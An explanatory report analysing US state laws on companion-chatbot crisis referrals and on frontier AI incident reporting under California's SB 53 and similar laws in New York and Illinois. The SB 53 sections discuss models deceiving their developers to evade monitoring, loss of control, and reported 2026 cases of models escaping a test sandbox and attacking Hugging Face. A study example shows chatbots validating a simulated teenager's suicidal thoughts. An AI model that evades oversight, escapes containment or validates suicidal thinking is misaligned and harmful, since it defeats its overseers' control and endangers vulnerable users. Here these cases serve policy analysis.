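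That last difference can be large. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five models. They sent each question 100 times through the model's public website and 100 times through the programming interface that other companies use to build apps. The models answered directly in 77.4% of responses through the programming interface and 62.2% of those through the websites. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, the shares were 24.8% and 4.6%.

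A direct answer can include a hotline number, so these percentages are not referral rates. But they show that a company's consumer product can behave quite differently from the model underneath it. A small companion app built on that model may therefore issue far fewer referrals than the developer's own product would for the same messages, unless the app's makers add safeguards. Cantor and colleagues gave the models no instructions when testing them through the programming interface, and they expect most real apps to fall between the two results.

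### A fall in referrals with the same messages

The closest thing to a real example of the worked calculation comes from tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT that summer before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterward. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that three child psychiatrists judged 201 of the 390 mental health prompts to need a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of those prompts before the launch and 23% after it. It also recommended a specific medical or mental health professional less often (58%, down from 68%), but told the user to involve a trusted adult more often (94%, up from 87%).

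An operator that counted only hotline numbers would have recorded about 66 referrals in the first test and 46 in the second, a fall of 30%, even though the users wrote the same things. An operator that also counted advice to tell a parent might have recorded nearly the same number in both tests. Some prompts would not have triggered SB 243's duty because they covered other conditions, including eating disorders.

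OpenAI told Engadget that the findings were inaccurate because much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. That is a serious objection to the institute's separate finding that parents received no alerts, but it is less clear why the timing would affect hotline numbers in ChatGPT's replies. The sample size is a better reason for caution, because with 201 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points a few times in a hundred. The institute takes money from AI companies and, according to Engadget, from the OpenAI Foundation, but says it keeps full editorial control.

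Long conversations may lower the count further, and many of the lawsuits involve them. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), testers found that chatbots replied appropriately to clear statements in brief exchanges but missed hints and became distracted as conversations went on. Rein and colleagues found a smaller gap. Average scores were 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for conversations, most of which had three user messages. OpenAI's 99% suggests that its newer models have improved here, but outsiders have not confirmed that figure on real conversations.

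### Whether a referral helps

SB 243's total includes every notice, whatever else the chatbot wrote. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes conversations between several chatbots and a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. In one reply, Grok 4.3 gave her two crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape as a desire for peace and suggested distractions, without a referral. The researchers marked both replies as validating harmful beliefs, but only Grok's could count as a referral under SB 243. The researchers chose these two replies as illustrations, so they don't show how often chatbots respond in either way.

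There is very little evidence on whether users act on a referral. None of the tests above followed real people after they saw a hotline number, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that such messages are easy to ignore. The nearest figure concerns reminders to take a break. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that in nearly half of the teenage conversations with a reminder, the user paused or left within five minutes. Some of those users would have left anyway, and the figure includes no comparison with similar conversations without a reminder. Phoning a stranger about suicide is also much harder than closing an app. An operator could record how many users tap a link to a crisis line, but it wouldn't know about a call from another phone or a conversation with a parent.

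### Psychosis and mania without suicidal statements

Some of the most alarming allegations about chatbots involve delusions. The California Assembly committee lists the case of a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. It also cites a San Francisco psychiatrist who had treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use.

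Under SB 243, a man who tells his chatbot every night that his neighbours are reading his thoughts does not add to the count of crisis referrals if he never mentions self-harm or wanting to die, however ill he becomes and however often the chatbot agrees with him. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a service with a million weekly users would have about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that number could double without affecting the referrals the law requires.

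The total might include some of these people by accident. In OpenAI's own example of a good reply to a user with delusions, ChatGPT mentions 988, the US crisis line, although the user has not written about suicide. That reply would be counted if the operator logged every mention of 988, but not if it logged only responses to suicidal statements. Readers could not separate the two groups from the total alone.

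### Uses of the count

A total above zero at least shows that the operator's software sends notices to real users, even though many of those notices are false alarms.

A report of zero referrals can be more informative. If a companion app has 100,000 weekly users, they express suicidal intent at a tenth of the rate OpenAI estimated, and the filter misses half of those who do, it should still flag seven or eight people a week. That would be several hundred over the year if they were mostly different people. If the operator reported no referrals, the most likely explanations would be that the filter wasn't running, that the logs missed hotline numbers in replies, or that the operator defined a notification very narrowly. A hobbyist with 300 users could truthfully report zero, since on the same assumptions the app would flag about one person a year. To tell these cases apart, the state would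 need to know roughly how many users each service has, which is easy for ChatGPT and much harder for an obscure app.

Comparisons between operators are close to worthless because their filters and notices differ. A single operator's yearly totals are more comparable, provided that it keeps the same filter, rule for repeated notices and definition of a referral. An operator that needs to change its filter could run the old and new filters together for a few months and record how much their counts differ.

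Suppose a company's total fell from 400,000 to 90,000 while its audience grew. The share of people with suicidal thoughts rarely changes that much in a year, so something the company did almost certainly caused the drop, and the state would have good reason to ask about it. The protocol descriptions in the two reports might mention a new filter. A 10% drop would be less suspicious, because a small adjustment to the filter could easily cause it.

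## What did the companion chatbot laws of 2026 add?

SB 243 doesn't require operators to keep conversations, which a regulator would want to read when investigating a sudden drop in a company's referral total. California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, requires operators to keep some conversations with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Its short title, Adam's Law, presumably refers to Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The law also requires operators to accept reports from outsiders, and larger operators to hire auditors. Very little of the information from these records, reports and audits will go to the state.

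Most of these duties apply only to operators that allow users under 18, and protect only those users. The nineteen-year-old in the earlier examples is not covered, so Adam's Law would not stop her app's operator from deleting her messages after a month. The preservation duty also seems not to apply to an operator that bans children but fails to notice a fifteen-year-old who lied about her age.

### When an operator must keep a child's conversations

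The preservation duty is in section 21812.5 of California's Business and Professions Code and starts on 1 July 2027. Under the Legislature's final text, it can apply if the operator has given an emergency notice about a child or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed.

The emergency notice is part of the law's crisis protocol. An operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a quick way to reach the 988 line or another crisis service. The law uses the word "notice" only for the parent option, and the National Law Review also describes this as a trigger for notifying a parent.

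If a fifteen-year-old has an account with no parent attached and the operator concludes that she is about to kill herself, the operator can comply with the crisis protocol by showing her a button that dials 988. It can do this without notifying a parent, in which case this event alone does not require it to keep the conversation.

The knowledge trigger is harder to interpret. The operator must know of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. "Based on" could describe how the operator knows, as when a boy tells the chatbot that he cut himself last night. This reading makes little sense for deaths, because a dead child can't tell the chatbot what happened. The phrase could instead describe why the child came to harm, so that the operator must know the conversations led to it. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute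 pointless, which favours the causal reading. But under that reading, a company that denies its chatbot contributed to a death could say it doesn't "know" that the conversations led to it.

On either reading, suspicion alone does not trigger the duty to keep records. A cautious operator would still keep them whenever it learned that a child had died and found conversations about self-harm, without waiting to establish the cause. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve evidence anyway, so the new duty matters most in the months before anyone threatens to sue.

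The operator must keep any record of a conversation with that child that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in a usable and exportable form, for at least three years. The operator also may not delete the child's account during that time. California normally allows two years to file a wrongful death suit.

The duty doesn't cover conversations that do not indicate self-harm. A chatbot might spend weeks encouraging a girl to confide in it instead of her friends, and those exchanges could explain a great deal about her death. The law doesn't mention the model version or active safeguards, which an investigator would need to know to reconstruct events. It also can't recover messages that the operator erased before learning of the harm.

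### Reports from outsiders

The enacted California law creates two incident reporting channels, and the Attorney General runs only one of them. Both are meant for reports from people other than operators, and neither requires operators to report anything. The State Senate press release described a single mechanism overseen by the Attorney General.

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must offer a public mechanism for third parties to report "an incident regarding a child safety risk" directly to the operator. The term covers risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination. Because the definition refers to risk, near misses qualify. For example, a teacher who saw a chatbot advise a pupil to hide her self-harm from her parents could report it before the girl was seriously hurt.

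The law doesn't require the operator to answer, investigate, count or pass on these reports, so an inbox that nobody reads might satisfy the wording. The channel may matter more for its effect on the preservation duty. If a school counsellor used the channel to report that a pupil had died after months of talking to the chatbot, the operator could hardly claim not to know about the death, though it could still dispute the cause.

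The Attorney General's mechanism is due by 1 January 2028 and will take consumer complaints "relating to companion chatbots". Complaints need not involve children or harm, so the nineteen-year-old's mother could file one, and so could a subscriber who wants a refund. The complaints will be no better than press reports for estimating rates, because people choose whether to complain. But they will reach an office that can sue, without going through the company first. The law does not require the Attorney General to publish them.

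### Audits from 2029

Operators that allow child users must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot to the public if that is later. They must then have another audit every two years. An operator also needs a new audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An earlier draft would have required annual audits, according to a California Legislature analysis.

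The auditor examines whether the operator has policies and controls that comply with the law and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. The report must also describe any material deviations from the law, but it does not have to include the number of children harmed or the number of outsiders who reported incidents.

Until 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the audit section, but not from their other duties. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, so the first audits will mainly concern large companies with general assistants. Startups had objected to the bill's costs through a trade group, the American Innovators Network.

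SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors. The version that relies on AB 1405 applies only if that law takes effect by 1 January 2027. This condition should be met, because CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the bill became law on 9 September 2026, and California statutes ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January. This version omits the other version's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The Legislature presumably left out the independence rules because AB 1405 has its own for registered auditors.

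The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, the same date by which the state must open its register of auditors. Many operators will have to commission their audits in 2028, possibly before any auditor has registered. SB 1119 still defines the auditor as an independent third party, but AB 1405's detailed conflict-of-interest rules may not yet bind the firms doing these audits.

### What reaches the state

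Under Adam's Law, the only document operators regularly send the state is a summary of each audit. They must send it within 30 business days of receiving the audit, so the first summaries may not arrive until early 2029.

| Duty or channel | Where the information goes | From |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for a new or substantially modified chatbot | Stays with the operator | 1 July 2027 |
| Child safety policy | Operator's website | 1 July 2027 |
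| Incident reports from third parties | To the operator | 1 July 2027 |
| Preserved conversations | Stay with the operator | 1 July 2027 |
| Consumer complaints | To the Attorney General | By 1 January 2028 |
| Audit summary | To the Attorney General, with a high-level version on the operator's website | First audit by 1 January 2029 |
| Full audit report | Stays with the operator unless the Attorney General requests it for cause | First audit by 1 January 2029 |

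No clause requires an operator to report a death to any authority. If learning of a death triggers the preservation duty, the operator must notify a parent if practicable, but the parent will nearly always know already. The Attorney General might learn of the death from a consumer complaint. An audit summary might also mention it if the auditor linked it to a material deviation from the law.

SB 243 still requires an annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, because SB 1119 amends only section 22602 of the earlier law's chapter and the reporting duty is in section 22603. The amendment deletes special rules for known minors but keeps the crisis protocol and referrals for users of all ages. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules take effect on 1 July, which seems to leave a six-month gap in the rules specific to minors.

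Adam's Law could also change the SB 243 totals. From July 2027, default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, which should reduce use and therefore referrals. The more detailed crisis protocol for children could increase referrals. A company's total may therefore differ between 2026 and 2027 even if the same share of its users is suicidal.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Only the Attorney General can also seek an injunction. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue under this law over the crisis protocol, default settings and harmful replies, but not over a missing incident channel, a deleted conversation or a skipped audit.

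Penalties counted "per affected child" suit these record-keeping duties poorly. An operator that deliberately deleted a dead child's conversations might face a penalty of only $15,000, although a court could impose separate sanctions if a lawsuit was already foreseeable. If an operator skipped an audit, a prosecutor might argue that every child on the service was affected, while the company might argue that none was. The penalties cover only violations of the new chapter, so they do not apply to an operator that fails to file its SB 243 report.

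### AB 1988 and its fuller records

Another California bill, AB 1988, the PAUSE ("Preventing AI User Self Endangerment") Act, would have given the state far more detail about individual crises. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026, and Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored it. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting it in the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

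The bill defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context, not keywords alone. Under the April version, the first such statement would have led to a warning and contact details for 988. A second within 72 hours would have made the chatbot stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The original bill proposed an automatic 20-minute pause.

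Operators would have had to document every credible crisis expression they detected, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response to a pause. From 1 January 2028, they would have had to report these items each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, without personal information.

If the operator treated the nineteen-year-old's wish not to wake up as a desire to harm herself, her six messages would add between one and six notices to a total under SB 243. Under AB 1988, the operator would also have recorded each message it detected, when and for how long the chatbot stopped talking to her, and what the company did next. The bill would have restored something close to the count of detected suicidal ideation that the Legislature removed from SB 243 in September 2025. It would also have covered threats against other people, which SB 243 does not cover.

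Human review could have helped with false alarms too. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 11,335 users, most of them wrongly. If a fifth of those users had triggered a second flag within 72 hours, moderators would have reviewed about 2,270 pauses a year. The company could have used their decisions to estimate how often its filter was right about users it flagged twice.

The bill didn't explicitly require operators to report whether moderators agreed with the software, though the state might have inferred this from what happened after each pause. It was also unclear whether operators would report a list of events or only totals. The bill didn't require them to report the number of users, what the chatbot had written, or what happened to the user later. It also set no time limit for the review, so a small operator without night staff could have cut off a distressed user for many hours.

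AB 1988 passed the Assembly but never had a hearing in the Senate. Pellerin cancelled three hearings in June 2026. The Legislature listed the last, on 26 June, as the final hearing. The two-year session ended on 30 November and unfinished bills do not carry over, so the bill has almost certainly died. Adam's Law does not include the bill's reporting duty.

### Washington and Oregon

Washington and Oregon also require yearly referral counts, but operators must publish them online instead of sending them to a state agency. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes this as a change to California's model.

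The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to disclose "the number of crisis referral notifications issued to users in the preceding calendar year". Operators must post this number, with details of their crisis protocol, on their website and inside any app that offers the chatbot. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post a report on a public website by 31 December each year, giving "the number of times during the calendar year preceding the report" that they provided a referral and describing their protocol. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to send this report to the Oregon Health Authority.

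The first useful figures could come from Washington within weeks. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the preceding calendar year will be 2026. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that operators may not have to count referrals made before then. But the law covers notifications "issued to users" and doesn't limit them to notices it required, so the more natural reading is that operators must publish their 2026 counts from the first day. If they do, anyone will be able to compare those counts with the 2026 totals that California is due to receive from July.

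Oregon's first reports may be nearly useless. A report posted in December 2027 must cover 2026, but the law requires operators to count only referrals made "under subsection (3)", which was not in force in 2026. An operator could therefore truthfully report zero. The first meaningful totals, for 2027, may not appear until December 2028.

The three states also count different things. Washington requires an operator's protocol to identify expressions of eating disorders as well, so the same company could report more referrals there than under California's definition. Oregon is more exact about what a referral must contain. It must give contact information and a hyperlink for 988 or, for users under 25, for an accredited youth helpline, so a hotline number without a link would not count. None of the three laws makes clear whether the count is limited to referrals within the state, and Washington's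 definition of a user has no geographical limit.

Oregon's law may not cover general assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes its definition as narrower and based on behaviour, while California's and Washington's definitions depend on what a system can do. In Oregon the system must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and it must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and carry on a personal dialogue. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was not designed for this. Washington's definition omits the phrase about social needs in California's SB 243, so it probably covers ChatGPT even more clearly than SB 243 does.

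| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals counted | For suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | The same, with eating disorders included | For suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent |
| Recipient | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | The public, on websites and in apps | The public, on a website |
| First count due | From 1 July 2027, with no deadline | 1 January 2027, on the more natural reading | 31 December 2027 |
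| Year it covers | 2026 | 2026 | 2026, but possibly zero |
| May the report include other information, such as user numbers? | No | Yes | Yes, but nothing that identifies a person |
| General assistants covered? | Very probably | Very probably | Doubtful |
| Enforcement of the count | Mainly private lawsuits | State consumer protection law | Private lawsuits |

California's "only" clause keeps operators from including user numbers in the official report. Operators in Washington and Oregon may publish those numbers alongside their referral counts, but neither state requires it, and a company whose referral rate looks high has little reason to do so.

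Published figures are also harder to track than reports to a central office would be. Washington and Oregon don't maintain a list of operators or a shared page for the figures, so a researcher would have to find each company's disclosure and might not notice that an obscure app had published nothing. Washington's law requires only the preceding year's number, so an operator could replace the old figure every January, and there may be no record of how its count changed unless someone saves the pages.

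Washington has the clearest means of enforcement. A violation of HB 2225 counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which the Attorney General can enforce without an injured user having to sue. Oregon relies on lawsuits by individuals who have lost money or property or suffered another injury, so a missing report there raises much the same problem as in California. Oregon's final text allows statutory damages of $1,000 per violation, although the Future of Privacy Forum chart lists such damages only for California and Washington.

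### Other states

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026, the same states that MultiState names. These laws focus mostly on disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, protections for minors and crisis protocols. Only Washington and Oregon clearly impose a duty to publish referral counts.

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed proposals for some form of public reporting in three other states, Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, as of February 2026. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill, HB 2311, in June, and Hawaii's SB 3001 was then awaiting its governor's signature. Nebraska enacted a chatbot law, but a reporting clause in a February proposal is weak evidence that the final law contains one.

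## When must a frontier developer report an incident to a US state?

California's SB 53 requires reports on single events within days, but only from companies that train the largest models and only for four kinds of event. None of the chatbot laws requires a company to tell a state about a particular person's death.

### Which companies have to report

The duty applies to frontier developers, meaning developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and the number of training tokens (roughly, word fragments). By that estimate, a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

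The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. But the definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a small company that adapts somebody else's very large model with a little extra training probably has no duty to report. In the earlier example of a companion app that runs on another company's model, only the company that trained the model could owe the state a report.

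California keeps no register of frontier developers, and companies often keep their training figures secret. The California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the computing and revenue thresholds. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that a company falls under the law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

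Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty figure at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The harm must be large enough, and the model must also behave in one of the ways the law lists. It could give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It could also act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

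The definition excludes some very large disasters. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, directs each step of the attack, and causes $2 billion of damage. Because a human supervised throughout, the attack seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. A press release from the bill's author, California State Senator Scott Wiener, gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of what companies would have to report, but the definition covers only some of them.

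The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Because the law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable", a developer might argue that a disaster nobody anticipated doesn't qualify. A court would probably be unsympathetic to that argument if 51 people had died.

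### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report critical safety incidents, not catastrophic risks as such. The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" in four ways, which require different amounts of harm.

| Event | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised alteration or removal of them | Death or bodily injury |
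| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm, probably on the scale in the definition |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury requirement matters most for stolen weights. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a company's best model, and the company would not have to report it unless someone was hurt as a result. The reporting chapter's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out property damage from stolen weights, although the separate definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter includes it.

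Where the law requires an injury, an injury to one person is enough, even if it isn't serious. If a developer lost control of a model running a warehouse robot, and the robot broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. But the law doesn't define loss of control. It surely includes a model copying itself to servers its developer can't reach, but it is less clear whether it includes an agent ignoring an instruction for ten minutes before an engineer stops it.

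No court has settled how much harm must occur before a developer has to report that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that more than 50 people must have died or been seriously injured, or that the damage must have exceeded $1 billion. A government lawyer could argue more broadly that an autonomous attack capable of killing hundreds is reportable even if it injured only three people, because the law requires "harm" without repeating the figures.

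Deception is the only part of the definition that covers near misses. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so lying to a user is not enough. The deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgement on whether an incident meets these conditions. "Materially increased" gives it wide discretion, because a company can sincerely believe that a model which hid its activity for an hour was never going to cause a disaster.

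SB 53's evaluation exception applies only to deception, and only in tests meant to provoke it. Press accounts have made it sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If a model unexpectedly hid commands from its developer during a test of hacking skill, the exception would probably not apply. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated enough extra risk to require a report.

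### One user's death after a chatbot conversation

Suppose the nineteen-year-old in the earlier examples kills herself after months of conversation with her companion app, which is built on a frontier model. The model's developer would ordinarily have nothing to report under SB 53. Nobody tampered with the weights, and the model stayed on the developer's servers and replied to messages, as the developer intended. Even if its replies were dreadful, they did not subvert the developer's monitoring.

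Her death also falls far short of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If 60 users died after 60 separate conversations, the more natural reading is that these were 60 incidents, though a lawyer for their families might argue that they were one incident with a common cause. The model's behaviour also doesn't fit the list, which includes only murder, assault, extortion and theft. California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder.

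The same death could be reportable if the facts were different, even though only one person died. If an intruder had altered the model's weights so that it stopped discouraging suicide, and she died as a result, the developer would have to report an unauthorised modification that led to a death. The developer would also have to report if it had tried to withdraw the model, but a copy had escaped its control and encouraged her to die.

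The developer would still have to accept that the altered or escaped model caused her death. Companies dispute causation in wrongful death lawsuits and are unlikely to then concede it in a report to the state. A family's lawyer might also argue that a model has escaped control whenever it breaks its developer's rules about suicide. Many bad replies would then count as loss of control, and the injury requirement would be the only real limit. The Legislature probably didn't intend this, given how carefully it limited the other parts of the definition.

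### When the deadlines start

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The law doesn't define discovery, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to choose their own definition.

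The deadline can shift by weeks depending on what counts as discovery. Suppose an automated monitor raises an alert on 1 March, the security team comes to believe on 3 March that a model has deceived it, and an investigation confirms this on 20 March. The report is due on 16 March if the alert counts as discovery, 18 March if the team's belief does, and 4 April if only the confirmation does.

If the developer learns that such an incident puts someone at imminent risk of being killed or seriously hurt, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves it slightly unclear whether an urgent call to the police replaces the report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would do both.

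The 24-hour rule covers fewer emergencies than one might expect, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Apart from deception, that means harm must already have happened. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its stolen model to disable a hospital's ventilators, but nobody had been hurt yet, SB 53 might not require it to warn anyone. (Most companies would pick up the phone anyway, and other laws might oblige them to.)

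### What a report contains, and how many Cal OES has received

The reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Internal use means the company's own use of a model, which may not yet be on sale. The statute doesn't mention the model's name or version, the number of people hurt, the safeguards that failed, or what the company has done since.

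These four items are a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. A developer that learns something new after filing "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to. If a company reports on day 15 that it doesn't yet understand why a model deceived it, and finds the reason a month later, the state may never receive the explanation.

Cal OES had no official reporting system early in 2026 and gave developers contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq. By August it had opened a secure portal, which its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes as open to developers and the public. Cal OES does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received, though the yearly summary it must produce from 2027 may include a total.

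Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A total of zero incident reports would not settle the question, because it could mean that nothing had passed the threshold, that companies had read the definition narrowly, or that they had ignored the law.

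### Public reports and summaries of internal risk

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal. This could matter most for victims of an attack, who may know about it before the developer does. A company that finds an AI agent in its servers could report it without waiting for the agent's developer to admit responsibility, but the intrusion would still have to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

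Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They describe what might go wrong, so they are not incident reports, and the statute doesn't specify what they must contain. A summary might mention a near miss if the company's assessment discussed it. For a company with no critical safety incidents, these summaries may be the only regular information about internal risk that it must send the state.

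### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. This gap is odd because a start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a very large model before it earns much revenue. Its first product might be as capable as a large company's, and its security team might be less experienced.

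### How Illinois and New York differ

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different definition, then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. The New York column lists the penalties Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025.

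| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Public Act 104-0538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Close to California's since the amendments | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether linked to internal use | Date, reasons it qualifies and short statement, in the version passed in 2025 | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement; the state's reporting mechanism also covers internal use |
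| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's separate deadlines for ordinary and urgent cases. What starts the Illinois deadline matters as much as its length. A developer in Illinois must report once it has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished. In the example above, its report would be due on 6 March. A developer that defined discovery generously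 might think it had until 4 April to tell California.

From January 2027, that generous definition will be hard to defend. Neither California nor Illinois limits the duty to incidents within its borders, so a developer that operates in both states will usually have to report an incident to both. If it tells Illinois on 6 March that it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, it can hardly tell California that it has yet to discover one. The Illinois deadline may therefore speed up reports to California.

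Illinois also requires the report to go directly to its Attorney General, who can sue if it is late or missing. In California, the report goes to Cal OES, which may pass it on to other state agencies.

Illinois will have more information about which companies must report incidents to it. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, name a contact person, and renew the statement every year. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. The list won't include smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

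From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. They will have to start reporting incidents to the state a year earlier, although California already requires such a framework.

### Should the threshold be lower?

SB 53's threshold is intentionally high. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met it when the law passed. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

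One good reason for a high threshold is that Cal OES must review every report a developer submits, so a broader definition creates work whether or not the reports are useful. An office that receives three reports a year can study each one and phone the company, but with 3,000 it would have to decide which to read first, and an urgent one might wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

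A narrow definition also costs companies less, and the Legislature noted in its findings the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A definition limited to catastrophic harm is less likely to go out of date than a list of specific security failures.

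The main objection is that investigators don't learn about near misses. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED asked how often models have gone out of control at companies that decided not to mention it. Outsiders can't tell, because a company that has disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents or several.

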